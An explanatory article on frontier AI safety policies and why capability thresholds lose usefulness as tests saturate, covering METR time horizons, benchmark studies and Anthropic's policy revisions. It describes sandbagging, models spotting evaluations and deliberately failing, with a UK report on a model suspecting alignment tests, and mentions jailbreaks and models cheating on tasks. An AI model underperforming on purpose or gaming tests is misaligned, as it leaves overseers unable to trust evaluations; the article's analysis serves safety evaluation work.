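# How long capability thresholds in frontier AI safety policies stay useful

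## What is a capability threshold, and what was it meant to do?

A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability in an AI model. The developer that sets it promises to have certain safeguards in place by the time a model reaches that level, and to hold the model back if the safeguards are not ready. The standard example is a model that could coach someone with ordinary scientific training through making and releasing a biological weapon. Its developer would have to keep the public from getting that coaching and keep thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

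Developers publish these promises in frontier safety policies, which set out how a company will assess and limit catastrophic risk from its most capable models. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Anthropic (2023) used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that would not have happened without the model. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind had its Frontier Safety Framework by mid-2024. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund counted eleven companies that had followed Anthropic by March 2026.

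### Rules for dangers that did not yet exist

The rule came before the capability, since no model in 2023 could do what the biological example describes. Anthropic judged that Claude 2 sometimes gave weapons-related information that was hard to find elsewhere, but too unreliably to add much risk.

In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), delivered in the UK that November, Anthropic's chief executive argued that AI's general improvement is predictable but the arrival of any particular skill is not. He compared this to a car industry in which each new model might spontaneously sprout a rocket booster. Safeguards also take a long time to build, and several teams at Anthropic had to hire heavily to have a reasonable chance of finishing the next set in time. A developer that waited for an ability to appear before starting on the safeguards would finish them too late.

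Capability thresholds also had a political purpose. The idea came from METR (then called ARC Evals), a nonprofit that tests AI models, and owed much to the researcher Paul Christiano. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) argues that people who disagree about the danger can still agree on what safeguards to require if models become dangerous. Those who expect dangerous models soon will expect the safeguards soon, while those who think the worry is premature will expect little more than the cost of some testing. The argument depends heavily on a condition METR added in brackets, that the evaluations must be "sufficiently accurate".

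The companies that set the first thresholds did not expect them to last. Anthropic described the process as "building the airplane while flying it". It defined only the level its models had reached and the next one up, and promised to define each further level before training models at the level below it.

A threshold's shelf life is the time during which people can still use it to tell safe models from unsafe ones, and during which reaching it still changes what the developer does. If no test can show which side of the line a model is on, the threshold has expired. It has also expired if everyone agrees that a model crossed it and the developer carries on without the safeguards it promised. (Carrying on because the safeguards are already running is a different matter. That is the promise working.)

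### The four parts of an if-then commitment

Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of if-then commitments and later led the 2026 rewriting of Anthropic's policy, explained it at length in a primer that the Carnegie Endowment published in September 2024. Under an if-then commitment, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay its work if they are not. Karnofsky worked through one biological example in full, which consists of a description of the ability, a test that stands in for it, the safeguards, and somebody who decides. Any of these can go out of date while the others stay sound.

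Karnofsky describes the threshold unusually exactly. A model reaches it if its advice would give someone with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Companies word their thresholds more loosely. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, conceded in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that setting thresholds in biology is hard. Most wordings are based on uplift, meaning how much better people do a harmful task with the model than without it.

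Measuring uplift requires a baseline. In 2023 Anthropic chose the search engines and textbooks available at the time. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of that policy, uses the tools of 2021. If each new model is compared with a world that already has the previous one, the measured uplift can stay small indefinitely while the total help available keeps growing. To avoid this, Anthropic left other advanced AI systems out of its baseline. But it also allowed that a model might drop to a lower level if society's defences improved, and Karnofsky noted that tight controls on DNA synthesis could put biological weapons out of reach even for people with expert advice. A threshold's description can therefore become outdated without any change in the models, because the danger they pose also depends on society's defences.

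The test is a substitute for the real experiment, which nobody can run because it would involve novices releasing actual weapons. Karnofsky listed substitutes in order of cost. Researchers can give people laboratory tasks that are as hard as the real ones but use a harmless pathogen. They can have a human expert play the AI over chat, to learn which steps beginners fail at and where advice helps most. Or they can give the model biology questions, as most testers were doing in 2024. Anthropic had gone slightly further with Claude 3, comparing people who used the model with people who had only internet search. In the passage Karnofsky quoted, the company reported a minor gain in accuracy and some time saved.

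Question sets work as rule-out tests. They are easier than the real threat, so a model that fails them is probably below the threshold. But a model that passes a biology quiz may still be useless to a beginner with a contaminated cell culture, so a pass leaves it unclear whether the model has reached the threshold. By February 2026, models were passing Anthropic's quick biology tests, so those tests could no longer rule it out.

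A model's failure on a test is evidence that it lacks a capability only if the testers tried hard to make it succeed. This effort, called elicitation, includes prompting, tools, extra attempts and further training. OpenAI tests with its highest settings and with a version of the model that almost never refuses, but still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. A test result can become outdated even if the model doesn't change, because users keep finding better ways to run it. In 2023, Anthropic tried to allow for this by counting a model as having crossed a threshold if extra work costing less than 1 percent of its training cost could get it there.

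Developers also leave a margin by setting an alert threshold below the dangerous level. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, roughly the computation a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. It aimed to set its alert thresholds a factor of six below the dangerous level and to test at every fourfold increase. At worst, a model just under the alert threshold at one test would be almost two thirds of the way to the dangerous level by the next, still inside the margin. This works as long as the dangerous level is known and ability keeps pace with computation. Anthropic also tested every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. It needed these extra tests, because by April 2025 OpenAI was reporting that advances in reasoning could unlock new abilities with less training than before.

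Karnofsky asked for safeguards strong enough that a determined person would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice out of the deployed model, and that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, since anyone who holds them can remove the model's training to refuse. The usual way to check a deployed model is to have a red team, a group of hired attackers, try to break it. But attackers keep inventing new jailbreaks (patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its rules), so a red team's failure is weak evidence that attackers will still fail months later. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own standard for biological misuse but declines to guarantee it against "continually adaptive attackers". Competition can also weaken safeguards. OpenAI reserves the right to lower its own if another developer releases an equally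 dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that it announces the change, the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and its safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's.

Someone has to review the evidence and decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. At Anthropic in 2023, a Responsible Scaling Officer reported each quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside panel with no financial stake in the company, and the board approved changes to the policy. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes recommendations, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the result. Test scores inform the decision but do not settle it; OpenAI refers to "holistic judgment". Incentives make this decision less reliable over time. The company that made the promise also chooses the tests, interprets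 them and can amend the text, and declaring a threshold crossed costs it more as its models earn more. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic itself came to see that it had a reason not to declare a high threshold crossed, because doing so would trigger expensive measures or a pause.

### Three companies, three vocabularies

Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. ASL-1 was for systems that plainly pose no catastrophic risk, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 was for the chatbots of 2023. ASL-3 was for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate alone. The analogy is imperfect, as Anthropic admitted, because the highest biosafety levels deal with existing pathogens and the higher ASLs were for systems that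 nobody had built. Since February 2026 the company has kept its ASL-3 protections but structured its recommendations for later thresholds around arguments for safety instead of numbered levels.

OpenAI uses two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and a Critical model could open unprecedented ones. In biology, a model is High if it gives meaningful help to novices, people with a basic technical background, in creating known threats. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can be connected to laboratory equipment and carry out the whole process without human intervention. High models require safeguards before deployment, and Critical models require them during development as well. OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, and committed to halting further development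 of such a model until it had.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, define them as levels at which a model may pose heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes measures against it. A model reached the original biological level if it significantly helped a non-expert develop known threats. The company at first planned to choose the matching safeguards case by case, so it defined the thresholds more clearly than the response to reaching them. In April 2026 it added lower Tracked Capability Levels to spot less extreme risks sooner.

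### Karnofsky's case, and his test of a good tripwire

Karnofsky also argued in the Carnegie primer that if-then commitments would give test designers a definite target and companies a schedule. A company that expects the biological ability in a given number of years can work out how many security staff to hire now. Regulators could start from practices that others had already tried. He imagined a year or two of voluntary commitments, then formal standards and outside audits, with law perhaps soon after.

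Karnofsky acknowledged that many of the tests and safeguards of 2024 might look ill-conceived after another year or two, and that no test will ever fully rule out an ability. He also cautioned that voluntary promises should not be expected to hold back companies racing for large profits, and that if only the careful developers keep theirs, the careless ones gain ground. To address this last problem, Karnofsky and METR both suggested an escape clause. METR's version allows a developer to continue if others are pressing ahead dangerously and it has exhausted the alternatives, but it must tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work is no longer safe. The clause makes the promise easier to sign, but it also allows a developer to abandon the promise early because of a rival's conduct.

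Where should the lines go? Companies had published theirs with little explanation, so Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed five criteria for a "tripwire", his word for the capability that triggers the safeguards:

- It belongs to a plausible account of how harm would come about.
- The safeguards are hard enough to need preparation. If a cheap fix exists, the developer should simply apply it.
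- Without them the damage could be very high: a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion, even after society reacts. AI-assisted fraud may fail here, because banks would adapt after the early cases.
- The description is clear enough to guide the design of a decisive test.
- The ability might emerge relatively soon.

His six candidate capabilities were helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, strengthening a state's weapons programme, making persuasion far cheaper, boosting a state's cyber operations, speeding up the discovery of software vulnerabilities, and automating AI research. Developers can use reasonable criteria and still disagree about which capabilities to include. In 2025, OpenAI applied its own five criteria and removed persuasion from its framework. A few months later, Google DeepMind added a level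 for harmful manipulation to its own framework.

The fourth criterion bears most directly on how long a threshold stays useful. Vague wording does no harm while models fail easy tests, because those models are far from the threshold on almost any reading. Once models start to pass, developers can argue about what harder test a phrase like "meaningfully improved assistance" calls for. Karnofsky proposed pairing each tripwire with a limit eval, the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. In the biological case, the model would guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If it succeeded, the developer would have no practical way left to show that the model lacked the ability, and should arguably assume a strong possibility of danger and act. This is a good rule because developers know in advance what to do when they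 have no harder test to run, but the tests can take too long. When Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of this general kind, more powerful models came out before the results did.

### What Anthropic wanted its thresholds to do

When Anthropic announced the third version of its policy in February 2026, it listed four things it had hoped the original would achieve (Anthropic, 2026). The first was to create an internal forcing function. If a model could not launch without certain safeguards, the whole company would have a reason to finish them. Anthropic says this worked. To meet the ASL-3 standard, it built classifiers, which are separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous biology and chemistry, and it turned on the full set of protections in May 2025.

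Anthropic also hoped for a race to the top, in which other companies would copy the policy and governments would then draw on it. Other companies did copy it, but it is hard to say how much Anthropic caused this, since METR was advising several parties on the same idea at the time and governments soon took it up. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the UK government announced that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, would publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each company would name the point at which severe risks became "intolerable" unless mitigated, and in the extreme case would not develop or deploy a model at all. The UK government also reported at the close of the summit that 27 nations had agreed to work on shared thresholds.

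The Seoul commitments spread the model in a looser form. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, lets companies define thresholds by capability, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or other factors. Companies can change their approach as the science develops if they publicly explain why. The text ends by requiring that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

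Anthropic's other two hopes depended on that. It wanted thresholds to build consensus about risk. When a model reached one, the company would apply the safeguards itself and use the evidence to persuade other developers and governments to do the same. It also wanted to prepare for collective action at the higher levels, where it doubted that any company could do what was needed alone. The clearest example is security against the most capable state attackers; the research organisation RAND has called its top standard "currently not possible". Neither hope worked out as planned. Governments acted slowly, and Anthropic found the thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had anticipated. Its models had clearly come close to some of them, but the company could not say for certain whether they had crossed, so it had only a weak case to present to others.

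## Why do the tests behind a threshold stop working?

Anthropic could not say whether its models had crossed some of its thresholds because it relied on rule-out tests, which are conclusive only while models fail them.

### What a fail shows, and what a pass leaves open

Any model that could coach a novice through making a biological weapon could also answer written questions about laboratory problems, so failing such a quiz is evidence that a model is below the threshold. Passing shows only that the model has one of the skills a coach would need. It may still lack others, such as noticing that the novice has described a problem wrongly or giving consistent advice over months of work.

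As an invented example, suppose there is a 10 percent chance, before any testing, that a new model is over the threshold. Models over the threshold pass the test 98 percent of the time, and models under it pass 20 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, a fail cuts the probability that the model is over the threshold to about 0.3 percent and a pass raises it to about 35 percent, so both results are useful. Now suppose that AI improves until even models under the threshold pass 95 percent of the time. A pass then raises the probability only from 10 percent to 10.3 percent, and because nearly every model passes, testers usually learn almost nothing from the test.

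Once a test is saturated, a developer can't use it to tell whether a model is above or below the threshold. The model didn't fail, so the result doesn't rule out the capability, but the test was too easy to show that the model has it.

Tests that models already pass can be replaced with harder ones, but only up to a point. If a test is harder than the threat, a dangerous model might fail it, so failing it no longer rules out the danger. A useful test must therefore be harder than what models can already do but no harder than what the threat requires, and that gap narrows with every release. Once a model is over the threshold, no valid rule-out test is left that it would fail, so running out of tests is the correct result. But tests can also run out because nobody has written the next one yet, and the two cases look the same.

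### How quickly models outgrow benchmarks

The best systematic evidence on saturation comes from ordinary benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, examined 60 widely used text-based benchmarks. It calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically alike and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are alike but still far below that level, it calls the benchmark stagnated, since a better kind of model might make it useful again.

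To measure this, the study divides the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the statistical uncertainty in that gap. If the result is R, the saturation index is exp(−R²), which equals 1 when the scores are the same and falls towards 0 as they spread out. Larger tests have less uncertainty, but the study deliberately reduces the effect of size by using the square root of the number of questions, so a benchmark with 400 questions counts as if it had 20. If the best model scores 95 percent on this benchmark and the fifth scores 92 percent, the uncertainty is about 7.8 percentage points and the index is 0.86. If the fifth model scores 80 percent instead, the index is 0.11.

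Of the 60 benchmarks, 29, or nearly half, scored 0.7 or more, which the study counts as high saturation, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9. That total is less reliable than the comparisons between benchmarks. When the researchers changed the discount for size, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only about a fifth of them stayed in the same one of the study's five bands.

The researchers tested six common beliefs about what makes a benchmark last.

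| Which benchmarks should last longer? | What Akhtar and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Private ones, with hidden questions | No meaningful difference, though only 4 of the 60 were private |
| Those with open-ended answers | No meaningful difference between 31 open-ended and 28 closed-ended benchmarks of similar age |
| Multilingual ones | Fewer were saturated, but they were also younger (33 months on average, against 49 for English-only ones) |
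| Those that people wrote by hand | Expert-written ones held up better at similar ages; fully synthetic ones were too new to judge |
| Newer and less popular ones | Older ones were somewhat more saturated; popularity made no significant difference once age was taken into account |
| Those that don't build questions from templates | No significant difference |

Four private benchmarks are too few to show that secrecy never helps, but there is good reason to expect little from it, because a model that can't memorise the answers can still get better at the subject. Asking for an essay instead of a multiple-choice answer doesn't prevent that either. A developer may have other good reasons to keep its dangerous-capability tests secret, but it shouldn't count on secrecy to make the tests last longer.

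In a simple comparison, older benchmarks were only modestly more likely to be saturated. The share rose from 43 percent of those less than two years old to 55 percent of those more than five years old, and this trend was not statistically significant. The 43 percent is the worrying figure for anyone planning a threshold, because those benchmarks had stopped separating the best models in less than two years.

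When the researchers analysed all the properties together, a benchmark's age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because they can detect smaller differences. Adding questions to tests of dangerous ability is slow, because each hard task can take an expert days to write and check.

The study measured whether a benchmark can still rank the best models, but a threshold needs a test that those models fail. If the five leading models all score 15 percent, the index will be close to 1, yet the test can still rule out an ability. If their scores range from 80 to 99 percent, a large test can rank them but can't rule out anything. The 29 benchmarks therefore show how quickly models catch up with tests in general, and shouldn't be counted as 29 failed rule-out tests.

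### Running out of tasks that models fail

METR's measurements of how well models handle long tasks show what happens when a suite of tests no longer has enough tasks that are hard for the models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50 percent chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It doesn't measure how long the model itself works, which is usually much less. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of their successful attempts to estimate each task's length. METR then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

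To fit the curve, METR needs long tasks that the model fails. Without them, METR can see that the model succeeds at everything up to a certain length but has to guess where it would start failing. By February 2026, METR had too few of these tasks. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's suite had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR put the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite therefore could not rule out that Opus 4.6 could handle a task as long as a working week. In May, METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

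Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doubted that her colleagues could write new tasks fast enough to keep up through the end of the year. She also suspected that the idea of a time horizon might break down. A month-long software project can be divided among several people in a way that debugging one failed test can't. If a model can reliably do 80-hour tasks, a team of copies might make steady progress on projects of any size, and making a task longer would then not make it harder for them. Cotra thought that this probably wouldn't fully work, because even a well-organised project goes better when everyone understands the whole of it. But if it works even for a large class of projects, lengthening the tasks will eventually stop producing tests that models fail.

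METR did manage to build new, harder tasks with checkable answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on these tasks, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra had forecast 24 hours by the end of the year, and in March she guessed more than 100. The 27-hour figure is nearer to her January forecast, but it comes from different tasks, so it doesn't show which guess was better. With enough work, METR could still find long tasks that the best public models fail.

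Kinniment and colleagues' title also says that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". Models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks, so much of what they still fail at requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score the results. The researchers found none of the evaluations useful, although they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

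Tasks like these can still put an upper bound on what a model can do, but the bound is weaker because it depends on a person's opinion of the work. A company that wants its model to be below a threshold can more easily dispute whether an evaluation design was good than whether a program crashed.

### Why the old recipe for benchmarks failed

*RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), published in May by the research group Epoch AI, gives a more general account of the shortage. It describes a type of benchmark that worked for years, with text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do within several hours. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is a typical example, and models have now saturated it. Newer kinds of test can also stop being useful quickly. On a benchmark that tests whether models can keep track of a very long text, no model had scored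 as much as 40 percent until Claude Mythos scored 80 percent.

Epoch AI advises giving up one of the usual features of a benchmark. A benchmark can use pictures instead of only text. When Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of an IKEA kit and asked which step of the instructions first used each one, the top models got about 40 percent right. A benchmark can also use much longer tasks, or work that only people can judge. The official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, marked AI solutions by the same rules as the students' solutions. Finally, a benchmark can go beyond what human experts can do, by using unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a computer can check. Epoch AI thinks there is plenty of room for new benchmarks of all these kinds, though they take more time and money.

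This advice is good for comparing models, but some of these routes are much better than others for testing a capability threshold. A model that fails to solve an open problem in mathematics may still be able to teach a novice a known laboratory technique, so failing a test beyond human ability is weak evidence that a model can't help with threats that trained people can already carry out. Picture puzzles help only if the threat involves the same visual skill, as reading a photograph of a laboratory bench might. Longer tasks and human judges are the most generally useful options, but they take the longest to prepare.

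### How long does a suite of tests last?

A simple calculation shows how little time testers have. Suppose the leading model has a time horizon of one hour, and the longest task in the suite takes eight hours. The horizon has to double three times, from one hour to two, four and then eight, to reach the end of the suite. At the recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling, that takes 10.8 months. At the seven-month pace that METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found for the years since 2019, it takes 21 months. In general:

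lifetime = doubling time × log₂(longest task ÷ current horizon)

The eight-hour limit is realistic. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks driving its original calculation had taken people eight hours or less.

METR took about ten months to replace each of its first two test suites, barely less than the 10.8 months in the example. It published the first suite in March 2025, the enlarged suite described in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) in January 2026, and results from its new tasks in November 2026. The example also assumes that each new suite begins with three doublings to spare, but the January suite began with fewer. Just over three months after releasing it, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The next results came more than six months after that warning, and in the meantime METR could not reliably measure how far the strongest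 public models exceeded 16 hours.

Adding longer tasks extends a test's useful life only a little. Doubling the length of the longest task adds one doubling time, or 3.6 months at the recent pace. To add a year, testers would have to make it about ten times as long, going from eight hours to two working weeks. Having two professionals attempt each of 40 such tasks would take 6,400 hours of skilled work, more than three years for one person. Testers could hire many people at once, but each attempt would still take two weeks.

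Trials with human participants have the same problem. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but newer models came out before its results did. Opus 4.6 arrived two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR's estimate of the time horizon rose from about five hours for Opus 4.5 to about twelve for Opus 4.6. At that pace, any trial that needs more than a few months to recruit people, train them and analyse their work will produce results about a model that its developer has already replaced. Even running METR's existing tasks on a new model takes at least one to two weeks, because the software breaks and people have to review suspicious results.

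These figures only approximate when a suite stops being useful. When the horizon reaches the suite's longest task, the model still fails about half of the tasks of that length. The starting horizon is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, found that the doubling time changes by less than 10 percent under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, so testers could be wrong by more than four months about when their suite will run out.

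Multiplying task length by the same factor can also add different amounts of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking a person between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The example avoids this range because it starts at one hour, but anyone who used progress on short tasks to estimate how long a test suite will stay useful would get it wrong.

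A larger doubt is whether the pace applies outside software. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models intensively because a computer can check the answers. Tests in other fields may last longer, but not if they are too easy to begin with. Anthropic's quick biology tests were already too easy for models by February 2026.

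### When a model fails for the wrong reason

A test can also stop working without becoming too easy. The best-known cause is contamination, in which questions and answers end up in training data and a model passes because it has seen them before. In a rule-out test this produces a false alarm, which is better than false reassurance, but the test no longer clears models that are in fact safe.

Faulty questions can make models look less capable than they are. Akhtar and colleagues recorded quality problems, including contamination, in 40 of their 60 benchmarks. They also cite OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, had tests that rejected correct programs. Scores had levelled off partly because of these tests, so anyone who took the plateau as a limit on the models' ability would have underestimated them. In their slides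 on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) consider saturation of a benchmark with known flaws the worst case, because it makes people think they have settled a question about capability when they haven't.

A fail is also unreliable when elicitation is weak. METR begins each evaluation by trying the model on a small set of practice tasks, choosing the software that gives it tools, and fixing failures that have nothing to do with ability. After the main run of about 1,000 attempts, it checks whether the model's text budget was large enough for it to finish its work. It also looks for passes the model got by cheating, and people review the suspicious runs before correcting the scores. METR has to repeat this work for every model. A developer in a hurry to launch might do less of it, which would make its model look safer.

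In the earlier invented example, only 2 percent of dangerous models failed the test. If poor elicitation raises that to 30 percent, the chance that a model which fails is dangerous rises from about 0.3 percent to 4 percent, even though the test itself hasn't changed.

This problem is harder to solve when models suspect they are being tested. A model could recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Better tools or more attempts won't necessarily help, because the model isn't trying. Such suspicion is now very common. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, reported that in 96 percent of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests how a model chooses to behave. Anthropic also found that the model voiced such suspicions more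 often than its other recent models did, and said that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

These results come from tests of conduct, not ability. A model that suspects it is taking an ability test may still do its best and get an accurate score, so the 96 percent figure doesn't measure how often models hide what they can do. It does mean testers can no longer assume a model is unaware of the test. The risk that a model fails on purpose probably also grows with ability, since a stronger model should be better at both spotting a test and failing it convincingly. If so, a failing score is least trustworthy for the models closest to a dangerous threshold.

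### Can a saturated test still serve as an alarm?

Some would reply that a test can be worth running even if it doesn't settle whether a model has reached the threshold. A quiz takes little effort to run, and if a model passes, the developer can follow up with a slower, more realistic test.

The reply is right about the first model to pass. In the invented example, that pass raised the chance of danger from 10 percent to 35 percent, which is surely enough to justify an expensive trial. But once every leading model passes, the developer learns nothing from another pass. The test remains useful for smaller models and for models from developers some way behind the leaders. If such a model fails after a serious attempt at elicitation, its developer can skip the trial.

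Passing a whole set of different tests is better evidence than passing one. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can reflect real mastery, and a model that has mastered every separate skill a threat requires is more worrying than one that has mastered only one. But real work is messier than the separate skills it requires, and OpenAI found that its models did worse on tasks its employees gave them than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the lengths of task that models complete 80 percent of the time. He estimated that extrapolations from METR's chart gave lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI had measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google had. Those ratios depend on how he converted one measure into another, and they concern research work, so they don't carry over directly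 to weapons or cyberattacks. But they suggest that even passing many tests can overstate what a model would achieve outside them.

An alarm's value also depends on how the developer responds to it. The developer should run a better test if one exists and can finish in time. Otherwise, it has to choose between treating the model as dangerous and trusting its own judgement that it isn't. Treating the model as dangerous makes sense when the safeguards are easy to put in place, because a false alarm then does little harm. It is much harder when the policy calls for a halt to development or for security against the most capable states. Few companies would stop work on their best model because it had passed a test that all of their rivals' models also pass.

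## How have companies rewritten their thresholds, and did they loosen them?

A developer that can't rule out a dangerous capability and doesn't want to stop work can also rewrite its policy, and can do so quickly. Anthropic promises to publish each new version with a record of the changes, but it may do so on the day the changes take effect.

Between 2023 and 2026, companies mostly tightened their rules on reporting and outside review. They loosened many rules that committed them to fixed tests or costly future safeguards, and Anthropic turned some of its promises into recommendations for the industry. The table sorts the revisions by the part of the if-then commitment they changed: the capability, the test, the safeguards or the decision. The companies would dispute some entries in the last column.

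| Date | Version | Main changes | Part changed | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | Original policy | – | – |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Six months between tests instead of three; no fixed tests or sixfold buffer; self-copying no longer triggers ASL-3; new AI research threshold; new internal reports | All four | Loosened on tests; tightened on reporting |
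| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; no promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Capability, test | Tightened on capability; loosened on tests |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | More insiders fall outside the ASL-3 security standard | Safeguards | Loosened |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | No more escalating ASLs; stronger safeguards become industry recommendations; new sabotage threshold; public Risk Reports | All four | Moved to recommendation; tightened on reporting |
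| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 | Clearer research threshold; explicit freedom to pause | Capability, decision | Clarified |
| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic 3.2 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers | Decision | Tightened |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | New wording for the novel-weapons threshold | Capability | Clarified, by Anthropic's account |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Narrower research threshold; fewer staff see full Risk Reports; Anthropic must disclose its redactions | Capability, decision | Loosened on the first two; tightened on the third |
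| December 2023 | OpenAI, beta | Original framework | – | – |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | Two lower levels and persuasion removed; other thresholds reworded | Capability, safeguards | Partly clarified; loosened on persuasion |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind, version 1 | Original framework | – | – |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 2 | Recommended security levels for its thresholds | Safeguards | Clarified |
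| September 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3 | New threshold for harmful manipulation | Capability | Tightened |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind, update | Lower Tracked Capability Levels | Capability | Tightened |

Anthropic's first four revisions came 222 days apart on average, and its next four about 34 days apart. Versions 3.1 and 3.2 each lasted 27 days. The frequent revisions in 2026 look worse than they were, because most of the text carried over each time and some of the changes fixed problems in a complete rewrite. In version 3.1, for example, Anthropic responded to readers who had found the research threshold ambiguous. The pace then slowed. When Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December 2026, version 3.4 was still current and had been in force for 147 days, longer than the previous four intervals combined.

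### What went wrong in Anthropic's first year

When Anthropic released version 2.0 in October 2024, it also reviewed how well it had followed version 1.0. Anthropic found four shortfalls:

- It finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline, and used the extra time to improve elicitation.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy specified for testing autonomy. On one reading of an ambiguous passage, it should have amended the policy too.
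- It left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests, such as having the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts.
- In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer between the alert threshold and the dangerous level.

Three days hardly matter, and Anthropic believed its replacement tasks better measured the same ability, which is doing work that takes an expert two to eight hours. Weak elicitation matters more, though Anthropic thought the risk of a large error was low.

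Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy set a safety margin of a factor of six in effective compute. To show that a model is that far below the dangerous level, testers have to predict what a model with six times as much effective compute could do. Anthropic said that its techniques could not give confident predictions of this, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. Version 2.0 dropped the number and asked for informal estimates of how further scaling would affect the results.

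Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk, which is plausible for the models of 2024. But it changed the rules behind the late tests and the missing buffer to fit what it had done.

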